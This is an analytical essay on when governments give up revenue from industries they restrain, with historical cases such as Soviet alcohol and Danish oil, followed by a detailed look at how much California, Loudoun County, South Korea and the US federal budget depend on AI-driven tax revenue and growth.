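The Soviet state had a monopoly on producing and selling alcohol. According to von Geldern's *Gorbachev's Anti-Alcohol Campaign*, it collected 25.4 billion rubles in taxes on drink in 1979, more than it raised from income tax. This was around 9% of the state's total revenue of about 280 billion rubles.

Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking in May 1985, two months after becoming Soviet leader. Officials saw alcohol as a major cause of early death and poor work. The government cut production, closed some liquor shops, shortened the hours of others and raised prices by 25% in 1985 alone.

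The restrictions cut official alcohol sales by two-thirds and raised prices by as much as 50%, according to Medical Xpress (2011), a science news site. *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* reports that total drinking fell by only about 25% between 1984 and 1987, because many people turned to home-distilled spirits. The state collected nothing on those, so its alcohol revenue fell by a larger percentage than drinking did.

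If sales fall by two-thirds and every buyer pays 50% more, revenue falls by half. Based on 1979 revenue, the state would lose nearly 13 billion rubles a year, or about 4.5% of its budget. This is only a rough guide to the actual loss. The government had arranged nothing to replace the money, and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed in 1986.

The campaign almost certainly saved lives. Between 1984 and 1987, men's age-adjusted death rate from circulatory disease fell by 9%. Deaths in Russia then rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, argue that the end of the campaign may explain a substantial share of this increase. Their longer study, *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, finds that the Russian regions where drinking and deaths had fallen most during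 the campaign later had larger increases. The collapse of the economy is a competing explanation, and it coincided with a surge in cheap alcohol.

The Soviet anti-alcohol campaign was effectively over by 1988. Lost revenue is an obvious reason, but *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes a policy that became less and less effective as the leadership turned to other problems. Home distilling reduced both the campaign's health benefit and the state's income. The timing fits lost revenue and weak enforcement equally well.

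### Denmark's oil and gas

In December 2020, Denmark's main parties agreed to cancel all future oil and gas licensing rounds and end production by 2050. The state had earned 541 billion kroner from the North Sea since 1972, according to the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020), but only 5.9 billion in 2019, about 0.5% of public revenue. It had collected 35.9 billion kroner in 2008, a year of record oil prices, according to the Danish Energy Agency's *Close to DKK 35.9 billion state revenue from oil and gas activities* (2009). That was nearly 4% of public revenue.

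Geology caused most of the decline. The Danish Energy Agency (2014) reported that oil output peaked in 2004 and had fallen by more than half by 2013. According to Hart Energy (2020), the climate ministry estimated that cancelling the licensing round and ending production in 2050 would cost a total of 13 billion kroner ($2.1 billion), but called the figure very uncertain.

That estimate made a political difference. Madsen, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Abandoning fossil fuel production*, report that as late as 2017 a large majority in parliament had backed a deal to encourage investment in oil. Radikale Venstre, a small centre-left party whose support Danish governments often need, had long thought it irresponsible to give up the income. The forecast of a small loss helped to persuade the party, as did the expectation that a distant deadline would leave the state owing oil companies little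 or no compensation. (Madsen and colleagues equate the loss with about 2.5% of one year's Danish tax, but 13 billion kroner is closer to 1%.)

Voters had made climate a leading issue in the 2019 election, so politicians also had something to gain. Cancelling the licensing round was a small loss, because the French company Total had withdrawn and left only one applicant. The agreement still allows some new licences near existing fields, as long as production ends by 2050. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies paper *Denmark's phase-out of upstream oil and gas* predicted that the agreement would affect production much less than the announcement suggested.

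Denmark is now deciding whether to allow more production before the deadline. Licences for its main fields run out in 2042, and TotalEnergies wants to extend them to 2050. Samira Nawa, a Radikale Venstre politician, called this "completely unacceptable" before the March 2026 election. Nawa is now the minister responsible, and by July the new government was considering the extension, according to B.T.'s *"Den grønneste regering" er åben for mere gas fra Nordsøen* (2026). The government said its main reason was to avoid relying on gas from Russia or the Middle East.

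The debate is now also about revenue. Nordsøfonden, which manages the state's 20% share of the licences, calculates that extending them would bring in an extra 26 to 48 billion kroner, according to B.T.'s *Nordsøfonden ser milliardgevinst ved længere olie- og gaslicenser* (2026). That is at least twice what the ministry expected the whole 2020 decision to cost. Nawa has suggested that the state could lose money from an extension, because it would have to pay for other measures to offset the extra emissions.

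Concito, a green think tank, puts the gain nearer 3 billion kroner. B.T.'s *Tænketank sår tvivl om Nordsøfondens milliardprovenu fra forlænget oliejagt* (2026) reports its objection that Nordsøfonden assumes high oil and gas prices and new fields that may never open. Nordsøfonden replies that it used a mid-range price scenario. Neither organisation is neutral, and nobody knows what oil will cost in the 2040s. The government had not decided by late November 2026.

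### When governments accept the loss

The table compares the four cases. The revenue shares for opium, Soviet alcohol and Danish oil are approximate.

| Case | Share of revenue before | What forced the decision | What replaced the money | Speed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's opium exports to China, 1907 | 5% | Parliament and the Chinese government | Higher opium prices at first, then nothing arranged in advance | Ten years planned, about six taken | Yes |
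| US alcohol, 1917 | A third before the war | Temperance campaigners, helped by the war | Income tax | About two years | Almost 14 years |
| Soviet alcohol, 1985 | 9% | A new leader worried about health and work | Nothing arranged in advance | Immediate | About three years |
| Danish oil and gas, 2020 | 0.5% | Climate campaigners and voters | Little needed | 30 years | So far |

Governments can restrain an industry even when they depend on its revenue. The United States banned alcohol, which had once provided a third of federal revenue through taxes, but only after it had introduced an income tax that raised more. It repealed the ban soon after income tax revenue fell sharply. New Zealand's coalition government also repealed the country's smoking law when it was short of money.

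A long timetable seems to help when no replacement revenue is ready. Cuts to India's opium exports and to Soviet alcohol sales each eventually reduced government revenue by roughly 5%. India had years to adjust and earned more than usual at the start, while the Soviet government took most of its loss within two or three years. But a long timetable also gives later governments time to change their minds, as the argument over Denmark's licences illustrates.

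Governments can restrain declining industries more easily because they have less revenue to lose. Danish politicians who had backed oil in 2017 voted three years later to end production, after seeing how little money was left. Opium also provided a smaller share of India's revenue by the time the British Parliament turned against it.

All four cases involved political pressure, so it cannot explain why some restraints lasted longer than others. Pressure was also not enough by itself. Britain's main anti-opium society had been campaigning since the 1870s, and American temperance groups for even longer. Both succeeded after the revenue they wanted governments to give up had become less important.

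Governments can also give up revenue more easily when someone else bears the loss. British MPs could condemn the opium trade without raising taxes on their own voters. Similarly, most of the excise revenue lost under the FDA's proposed nicotine limit would be state rather than federal revenue.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Replacement revenue, a long timetable, a declining industry and strong pressure can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and four cases cover at most four. The choice of cases also matters, because including Russia would weaken the pattern, at least as an explanation of when governments act. Russia banned vodka in 1914, when its state vodka monopoly supplied about a quarter of government revenue. It had no replacement ready and gave itself no time to adjust. The ban stayed in force after the tsar's government fell, and the Soviet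 government restored the monopoly in the 1920s.

A more serious problem with studying governments that gave up revenue is that it leaves out those that never tried. A finance ministry that talks a health minister out of a proposal may leave no bill, no vote and no public document. The opium trade is unusual because a royal commission examined it and published its reasons for letting it continue. A better test would compare how many of all serious proposals to restrict a profitable trade became law when the government's revenue share was high and when it was low. Even that would miss proposals officials dropped before anyone outside the ministry heard of them, so it would probably understate how often revenue prevents restraint.

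## How much tax revenue governments draw from AI

Few governments have a specific tax on AI like the ones they have on cigarettes. Some charge ordinary sales tax on AI subscriptions, but most AI-related tax revenue comes from employees who receive shares in technology companies, investors who sell shares at a profit, and owners of the data centers that run AI models. Budgets don't list this revenue separately, so a government's financial stake in AI is harder to measure than its stake in tobacco or oil.

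### How the money reaches public budgets

In the United States, the level of government that collects the money depends on the tax.

| Source of tax | Who collects it | What reduces or delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares paid to staff | Federal government and most states | Companies deduct the value of the shares from their own taxable profit |
| Capital gains (profits from selling shares) | Federal government and most states | Owners owe nothing until they sell |
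| Company profits | Federal government and most states | Losses at AI developers, and fast write-offs for equipment |
| Data-center buildings and computers | Counties, cities and school districts | Local tax breaks |
| Purchases of computers and electricity | States, often with a local share | Exemptions for data centers |

Sales tax exemptions for data centers may cost Wisconsin $1.5 billion between 2024 and 2028, according to *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026). In Port Washington, where developers are building a $15 billion AI campus, much of the early increase in property tax revenue will repay infrastructure costs. Maine and Nebraska have repealed their incentives, and several other states have restricted new ones.

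Federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of computers from taxable profit in the year they buy them, which delays tax without cancelling it. Suppose a company earns $30 billion before deducting the $25 billion of servers it buys that year. At a 21% rate, it pays about $1 billion in tax on the remaining $5 billion. If it earns the same the next year but halves its purchases, its taxable profit rises to $17.5 billion and its tax to about $3.7 billion. Unlike a slowdown in cigarette sales, a slowdown in data center construction could therefore raise tax revenue for a while, if the companies' other businesses stayed profitable.

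### California's gains

California is home to many of the companies whose shares have risen most during the AI boom. Its personal income tax provides about 60% of the revenue in the General Fund, the state's main account.

California now receives $14 billion in income tax that employers withhold from stock pay at ten large technology companies, according to *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), a web page from the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. That is about 13% of all the state's withholding and 6% of General Fund revenue. The share of withholding was about 10% in 2025 for a similar group of companies, according to the news site CalMatters (2026). Some of these companies paid their staff in shares long before the AI boom, so AI accounts for only part of this revenue.

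Capital gains are a larger source. *Revenue Estimates* (2026), a chapter of the governor's May budget revision, estimates that Californians realised $287 billion of gains in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. Taxed at about 10%, those gains would bring in $29 billion, or 12% of General Fund revenue. The gains equalled 8% of Californians' personal income, a level the state had reached only during the dot-com boom, the housing bubble of the mid-2000s and the pandemic. Share prices fell by at least 20% after each of those periods.

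State forecasters repeatedly underestimated the boom. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected an $18 billion deficit, but by January higher revenue had allowed the governor to propose a roughly balanced budget. In May the governor's forecasters added $16.8 billion to their revenue estimate for the three years to June 2027, almost all of it because of higher share prices. By September the estimate for those years was $53 billion, or nearly 8%, higher than in the budget passed in 2025, according to an analysis by state Senate Republicans that Marsden cites. The analysis attributed the increase to gains driven by AI.

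### How the 2026–27 budget used the money

California's legislature passed a budget in June 2026 that included $5.7 billion of new discretionary spending, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). Health programmes received almost 40% of it. About $1.26 billion went towards delaying planned cuts in payments to clinics and dentists under Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. Legislators also put $6.4 billion into a temporary account to help balance the following year's budget.

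Despite the boom, the state skipped a $5.4 billion deposit that the constitution would otherwise have required it to make into its main reserve, and put off $3.9 billion of funding for schools. The administration expected general reserves of $19.6 billion in June 2027, while the state's outstanding budgetary borrowing would be about $29 billion.

During the pandemic boom, legislators spent part of a temporary windfall on permanent programmes. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026), the annual cost of those in the 2021–22 budget was due to grow from $3.4 billion to $12.4 billion within a few years. The 2026–27 budget was more cautious, since 87% of its new discretionary spending was for one year only. But postponing cuts to existing programmes also keeps them dependent on money that may not last.

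### Why a progressive income tax makes California so exposed

California taxes high incomes at much higher rates than low ones and taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages. Suppose a town has 99 workers who each earn $80,000 and pay $2,500 in state tax, and one executive who earns $5 million, mostly from shares, and pays $600,000. The executive pays 71% of the town's state tax. If the executive's income halves and the tax on it falls to $275,000, the town's total income drops by 19% but its state tax drops by 38%.

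Capital gains also change faster than share prices. If an investor bought a share for $100 and its price falls from $200 to $150, the price has fallen by a quarter but the gain has fallen by half. The investor may also decide not to sell, and then the state collects no tax on the gain that year. Stock pay falls in line with the share price, because employees owe tax on what their shares are worth when they receive them.

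California spends most of its tax revenue in the year it arrives, unlike Norway with its oil income. The state's constitution requires legislators to pass a balanced budget.

### What a crash would cost

*The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published in November by the Legislative Analyst's Office, describes the boom as probably a speculative bubble. Its main forecast is deliberately lower than recent tax collections suggest, so that legislators do not commit money that would disappear if the market fell. It predicts a $2 billion deficit in 2027–28 even without a crash.

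That deficit could grow to $15 billion a year by 2028–29, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). Gabe Petek, who heads the Legislative Analyst's Office, told reporters that closing a gap that size would mean cutting essentially every service expansion since 2019–20 or introducing a new tax larger than the existing one on top earners.

The office also modelled an abrupt crash, with share prices peaking at the end of 2026 and falling throughout 2027. The deficit would then reach about $35 billion a year by 2028–29, and reserves of $19.6 billion would cover less than seven months of it. The crash would account for about $20 billion of the deficit, equal to 8% of General Fund revenue, and the other $15 billion would exist without it. Revenue would fall by more than $20 billion, but the state would also owe schools less because the constitution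 ties school funding partly to revenue.

Other estimates vary with the severity of the fall. The governor's forecasters calculated in May that a market drop of more than 20% during 2026, sustained to the end of the year, would cost the state $15 billion to $20 billion by June 2027. In the same month, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office's comments on the governor's plan, warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could cause a $100 billion revenue shortfall. After the relatively mild market decline of 2022, income tax revenue over two years was $65 billion below what the state had budgeted.

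*IPO helps state income taxes soar in November* (Sisney, 2026) reports that income taxes in November 2026 were $2.2 billion above the budget's projection, and that total tax revenue was already $7.7 billion ahead by the end of October. If that continued, the office's main forecast would prove too low. But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen by about 7% in two months.

Most restraints on AI would cost California at most the revenue it would lose in a crash. Requiring AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities might hardly change the companies' value. But a ban on training larger models could cause a crash if investors had been counting on future profits from those models, and the state would then lose revenue before the ban changed what companies sold.

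### Why company listings may bring in less than expected

Facebook's listing in 2012 brought California $1.3 billion in tax revenue when the company was worth $104 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that this listing produced about $1 billion of withholding that month. If California had collected the same proportion of Anthropic's value as of Facebook's, it would have received nearly $19 billion.

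The comparison overstates the difference, because more tax will come when employees and investors sell their shares. Part of the remaining difference comes from the design of stock pay. Technology companies often promise employees shares, which they receive after working for a set time. Under the older "double-trigger" design, employees also had to wait for the company to list, so years of stock pay became taxable at once. Under a "single-trigger" design, they receive the shares and owe tax once they have worked the set time. Many employees of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had already paid tax on their stock awards before SpaceX listed, according to RTTNews' *California poised for tax windfall from SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs*.

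Private companies also increasingly let employees sell shares to investors before a listing. Early sales and single-trigger awards mean the state receives some of its tax revenue sooner, and it may have spent some of that by the time of the listing. Borrowing against shares threatens revenue more, because an employee who needs cash can take out a loan instead of selling and owes no tax on the gain. If the employee keeps the shares until death, heirs can generally sell them without paying income tax on the earlier gain. Donating shares to charity can also avoid the tax.

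Because of these uncertainties, the governor's forecasters left the expected listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX out of their May estimates, a sensible way to limit dependence on a one-time payment. In November the state's total withholding was 42% higher than a year earlier, but only about 8% higher after removing the effects of the listing and a shift in payment timing around a holiday.

### Minnesota and New York

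In its November 2026 forecast, Minnesota projected a $5.7 billion balance for the 2028–29 two-year budget period. Marsden reports that officials credited AI-related investment with much of the improvement in the economic outlook, and named corporate profits and capital gains as important reasons for higher tax revenue.

However, the balance is a poor measure of how much Minnesota's budget depends on AI. About $5 billion was carried over from the current budget, and the remaining $0.7 billion is roughly 1% of a two-year budget of around $70 billion. Officials also expect a shortfall of $1.8 billion in 2030–31 as spending grows faster than revenue. Investment in AI has made Minnesota's budget easier to balance, but the forecast does not show that any large programme depends on that investment.

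New York may have more at risk. In October it raised its revenue projection for the current year by $8.1 billion, partly because of strong profits in finance. Wall Street earned $45.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 51% more than a year earlier, and the state comptroller named AI spending as one of several causes. A fall in AI shares would reduce the revenue New York gets from bankers' bonuses and trading profits, even though most AI companies are based elsewhere.

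### Loudoun County's data centers

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, DC, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors examined five localities with established data-center industries and found that the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue, with Loudoun the highest. Loudoun therefore depends much more on data centers than China does on tobacco, but well below the level of Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil.

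Most of Loudoun County's tax revenue from data centers comes from a property tax on their computers. The county taxes new computers on half their purchase price and lowers that share in steps to a tenth. Suppose data centers buy $1 billion of computers every year, keep them for five years, and pay tax on 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the price. The computers' taxable value would be $1.5 billion in a typical year. If purchases stopped, it would fall to $1 billion the next year and $600 million the year after. The county would lose 60% of this revenue in two years, even if every data center stayed open.

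Not all of that revenue depends on AI. Loudoun's data centers also store files, stream video and run company websites, and the county was collecting large sums from them before chatbots became popular. A limit on training AI models would hurt the county mainly because companies would buy fewer new computers.

Virginia's state government exempted data centers from about $928 million of sales tax in 2023 to attract investment, while counties collected property tax on the same data centers' computers. County officials have the largest fiscal stake. They can refuse permission for a new data center, but they have little say over how companies develop AI.

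### South Korea's chip exports

South Korea's government gains from AI by taxing the profits of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make most of the memory chips used in AI computers. Corporate tax from all industries provided about 23% of national tax revenue in 2025.

The chip downturn of 2023 shows how quickly that revenue can fall. Demand for memory in phones and personal computers slumped, and Samsung lost so much money in Korea that it owed no corporate tax for the year. Korea's corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion ($46 billion) in 2024. The drop equaled about 10% of all national tax collected in 2022, although other companies' weak profits contributed to it. Sales of memory for AI have since made SK Hynix much more profitable. It earned 47 trillion won in 2025, nearly four times its profit in 2021, so another slump could cost the government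 more.

Like an oil exporter, South Korea sells most of its product, chips, abroad. It could strictly limit AI within its own borders and still collect tax on chips sold to American data centers. It would lose far more revenue if the United States limited the construction of those data centers. South Korea therefore has little fiscal reason to avoid regulating AI at home, but a strong one to worry about restrictions in other countries.

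### Does AI cost the public more than it pays?

The AI boom has helped California's budget, but it may not have helped American public finances as a whole. In *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator), Ramzanali (2026) argues that AI contributes little to the tax base and has "almost certainly cost the public fisc far more than it has contributed". OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable but received $75 billion of federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4% and Amazon's was 1.4%, compared with the standard 21%.

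The $75 billion includes tax breaks for all of these companies' businesses, and some of it is tax deferred by fast write-offs, which the government may collect later. It therefore doesn't measure what AI costs the government. Ramzanali also counts decades of public research spending, much of which would have happened anyway. His strongest evidence concerns corporate tax, whereas California's windfall came from individuals. The governor's May forecast raised the total revenue estimate but lowered expected corporation tax by $1.6 billion, excluding a special tax on business partnerships.

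The federal government also taxes stock pay, but it keeps a smaller share of what it collects than California does. If an employee receives $100 of shares and pays federal income tax at the top rate of 37%, the government collects $37. The employer can usually deduct the $100 from its profits, which saves it $21 at the 21% corporate rate, so the government's net gain is $16. California withholds about $10 from the same pay. It taxes corporate profits at 8.84%, but only on a portion equal to the share of the company's sales made in the state. If that share is 12%, the deduction costs California about $1.

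Relative to its budget, the federal government depends much less on high share prices than California does. Taxes on capital gains from all industries usually supply around 5% of federal revenue, less than half their share of California's revenue. The federal government can also borrow to cover a bad year.

AI could also reduce federal revenue by replacing workers. Ramzanali cites an estimate that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. Suppose AI shifts 5% of wages to company profits, and the government taxes wages at 25% but profits at only 10%. The government loses labour taxes equal to 3.75% of its total revenue and recovers 1.5% by taxing the extra profits, a net loss of 2.25%. Revenue would fall unless the economy grew enough to make up the difference. This would be less of a problem for California if the companies' owners lived there and sold their shares,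 because the state taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages.

Interest rates might matter more. Companies borrow heavily to build data centers, which can raise the rates governments pay too. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue more broadly that people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, and that less saving means higher rates. The US federal government owes investors more than $30 trillion. Once it had refinanced that debt, an extra half a percentage point of interest would cost it over $150 billion a year, about 3% of its revenue.

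AI's contribution to any rise in interest rates is hard to separate from that of government deficits, inflation or war. AI might also raise growth enough to pay for the extra interest. But if AI investment does raise interest rates, restrictions on AI that slowed investment could save the federal government money on interest while costing California tax revenue.

### Which governments have a large fiscal stake

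The table compares these governments with those that depend on tobacco and oil. The last column gives the loss if the revenue in question fell by 30% and nothing replaced it. The South Korean figures are shares of national tax revenue.

| Government | Revenue counted | Share of revenue | Loss from a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 55% | 16% |
| Loudoun County | All data centers | 31% | 9% |
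| South Korea | Corporate tax from all industries | 23% | 7% |
| California | All capital gains, and stock pay at ten technology companies | 18% | 5% |
| China | Tobacco | 7% | 2% |
| Britain | Tobacco duties | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The figures for Loudoun, South Korea and California are upper limits on their dependence on AI, because each includes revenue from other businesses. But even if AI accounted for only a third of the California figure, the state would get 6% of its revenue from AI, nearly as large a share as China gets from tobacco. California and Loudoun have large fiscal stakes in AI today. South Korea probably does too, though its stake depends mostly on how much other countries spend on AI.

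Minnesota does not appear to draw much tax revenue from AI, and neither do states that have exempted data centers from most of their taxes. The federal government has more power to restrain AI than any state or county, but it collects little corporate tax from AI developers and could lose wage taxes if AI replaces workers. If it is reluctant to restrain AI, concern about losing tax revenue is unlikely to be the main reason.

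## AI's part in economic growth and household wealth

The US federal government collects little tax from AI developers, but it has much more to lose if the economy slows. In May 2026, two months after stepping down as President Trump's adviser on AI, the venture capitalist David Sacks wrote that in the first quarter "AI was already 75% of GDP growth", and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). The first figure doesn't subtract imports, which cancel much of AI's contribution to growth. The second claim is exaggerated, although a sudden stop could cause a recession.

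### Why governments fear losing investment

In a market economy, companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. The political scientist Charles Lindblom built a theory on this in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a new rule lowers expected profits, each company cancels the projects that no longer look profitable, and unemployment rises even if no company lobbies or threatens anyone. Officials who expect this may drop a proposal before any company complains.

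Governments often act against business, though Lindblom's theory seems to imply that they hardly ever can. David Vogel pointed out in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that around 1970 Congress passed major laws on clean air, product safety and workplace safety despite opposition from industry. Vogel thought companies had the most influence when voters worried about the economy and the least when voters took growth for granted. By that reasoning, AI companies are now in a strong position. The United States added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, according to Bove, and would have lost jobs without growth in health care.

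Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of the theory with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government can take a large share of profits without reducing investment if it designs the tax well. Suppose a company can spend $100 on servers and get $110 back a year later, a return of 10%. The government taxes profits at 40% but lets companies deduct whatever they invest. The deduction saves the company $40 in tax, so the servers cost it $60. It keeps $66 of the $110 after tax, which is still a 10% return on $60.

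The same tax does reduce investment while companies are waiting for it to start. If it starts next year, a company that buys servers today gets no deduction and still keeps only $66 of the $110, so it loses $34 and would do better to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that investment constrains a government mainly while companies expect a policy that has not yet taken effect.

Their solution works less well for restraints on AI than for taxes. A limit on the size of AI models would deliberately stop some investment, and no deduction could bring it back. A requirement to test models would cost companies little, but even proposing one could reduce investment if investors fear that stricter rules will follow.

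### Was AI three-quarters of growth?

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and then subtracting imports:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

An item's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. An item that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 37% adds about 0.7 percentage points. A small industry can therefore account for a lot of a country's growth if it expands very fast.

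Sacks's figure comes from this kind of calculation. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development added 1.52 percentage points, equal to 76% of that growth.

Consumer spending added 1.08 points, or 54% of growth by the same method. Together with AI's share, that comes to 130%. The total can pass 100% because other items, such as imports, reduce GDP, so AI's share doesn't mean the rest of the economy supplied only a quarter of the growth.

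The three categories also include much spending unrelated to AI, such as payroll software and drug research. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a narrower measure. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and attributes anything above the trend to AI. It then adds spending on data-center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The method is inexact because companies may have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI ones, but it avoids counting every software purchase as AI spending.

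### What changes after subtracting imports

Epoch AI also found that computer investment since mid-2023 has grown closely in line with US net imports of the processors used for AI. When an American company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. GDP doesn't change, because the server was made abroad.

Suppose an economy of $1,000 grows by $20, and companies spend $15 more on AI computers than they did the year before. The extra spending equals 75% of that growth. If $12 of it went to imported computers, AI's net contribution to growth, after subtracting imports, is $3, or 15%. Other industries produced the remaining $17.

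The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, but imports also rose faster than in the previous quarter. Consumer spending and private fixed investment, which include purchases of foreign goods, together grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, well above the 3.4% growth in domestic production.

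In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used the revised figures released in late November and found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. By this measure, AI's net contribution was close to zero in a quarter when the economy grew quickly. Subtracting imports would also lower Sacks's first-quarter figure, probably by a lot.

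An estimate of zero may be somewhat too low. BEA reported that companies added heavily to their inventories, and some of those goods may have been imported chips, which Chinn would have counted as imports but not as investment. He also left out data center construction, which uses more American labor, although he found that including it for the years up to 2025 would not change the overall picture.

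Building data centers has also created few lasting jobs, and Lindblom's theory depends heavily on voters' fear of losing their jobs. Bove cites an estimate from the American Edge Project, which advocates for the technology industry, that data centers now planned or under construction will create 4.7 million temporary jobs but fewer than 700,000 permanent ones. Even if the estimate is right, about 87% of these jobs will end when construction does.

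### Would workers and money move to other industries?

In September 2026, amid calls for slower AI development, a reader asked the columnist Matthew Yglesias whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and severely damage the economy. The reader worried that politicians would therefore keep racing to develop AI. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answered that people who subtract data centers from GDP wrongly assume that nothing else would change. He argued that the workers and money now going into AI would otherwise go to other uses.

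If a company cancels a data center, some of the electricians who would have worked on it will wire apartment buildings instead. The country loses the difference between what they would have produced at the data center and what they produce in their next job, and that difference could be small. Cancelling an order for imported servers frees no American workers, but the company no longer needs to borrow money to pay for the servers, so other borrowers may get loans more easily.

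If Yglesias is right, the AI boom should already be taking workers and money away from other industries, an effect economists call crowding out. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, finds several signs of it:

- Spending on buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers.
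- Homebuilding fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. It has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.
- Spending on other kinds of equipment has barely grown in two years, after adjusting for inflation.
- Computer prices, which had been falling for decades before the boom, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%.

The rise in computer prices is the clearest of these, because AI companies buy so many chips. The shortage of construction workers has another obvious cause: the government has deported many of them. Homebuilding is the hardest to interpret. Mortgage rates have risen by more than a percentage point in a year, and many economists blame AI borrowing for most of the rise in long-term interest rates. Dean Baker is not sure they are right, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep its own rate higher. If so, ending the AI boom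 would not make mortgages much cheaper, and fewer of the electricians would find work in homebuilding.

Even when workers and money move to other industries, they move slowly. A technology company can cancel a data center in a day, but a property developer needs land, permits and a loan before hiring anyone. In the meantime, laid-off workers spend less, and other people lose their jobs as a result. After the dot-com boom ended, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and homebuilding held up well. The recession was short and mild, but US employment did not return to its early 2001 level until 2005.

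A government can speed up the recovery. EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, a briefing from a left-leaning think tank, recommends the usual response to a recession: lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve and money for struggling families from Congress. The Federal Reserve would probably cut rates. NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?* summarizes research by Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, which found that since 1994 a 10% fall in share prices has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's main rate.

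Inflation could make such cuts harder. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5% in the second quarter of 2026, though only 2.1% in the third. A restraint phased in over several years would depend less on a rescue, because builders and lenders could plan for it.

### How share prices affect spending

AI may do more for growth through the stock market than through data centers. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend a little of the gain. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually express it as cents of extra spending a year for each extra dollar of wealth.

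The effect of stock wealth on spending is hard to measure because good news about the economy can raise both share prices and spending. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing regions of the United States. When the whole market rises, places where residents own a lot of shares gain the most. If those residents spend more, local businesses such as restaurants should hire more people, but factories that sell to the whole country should not. Hiring followed this pattern, which implied that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for each additional dollar of stock wealth.

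Other estimates range widely:

- Ma (2025) reported one of 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010.
- Beach, Gamber and Moran, in a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, put the effect at 3.4 cents in 2000 but only 2.6 cents in 2019. They explain the decline by the growing concentration of wealth, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). Rich people tend to spend less of each extra dollar.
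- Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, argues that the effect has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic. Share prices have risen enormously, Furman points out, but consumer spending is not an especially large share of GDP.

Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, suggests that Furman's method misses some spending. The official accounts treat buying a house as investment. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20% more than the cost of renting, so people who bought expensive houses may feel that they have spent their stock-market gains, though the accounts record these buyers as saving. Counting the difference between the two cost increases as consumption would add about $530 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP. Baker calls the idea speculative.

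A bigger weakness of Furman's comparison is that many things affect how much people spend, so consumption might have fallen as a share of GDP if share prices had stayed flat. The comparison between places deals with that problem better, but it relies on data from before the pandemic, when share prices were much lower. An effect of 2 to 3 cents seems more likely than 1 cent, although Furman's estimate is a good reason not to be confident of that.

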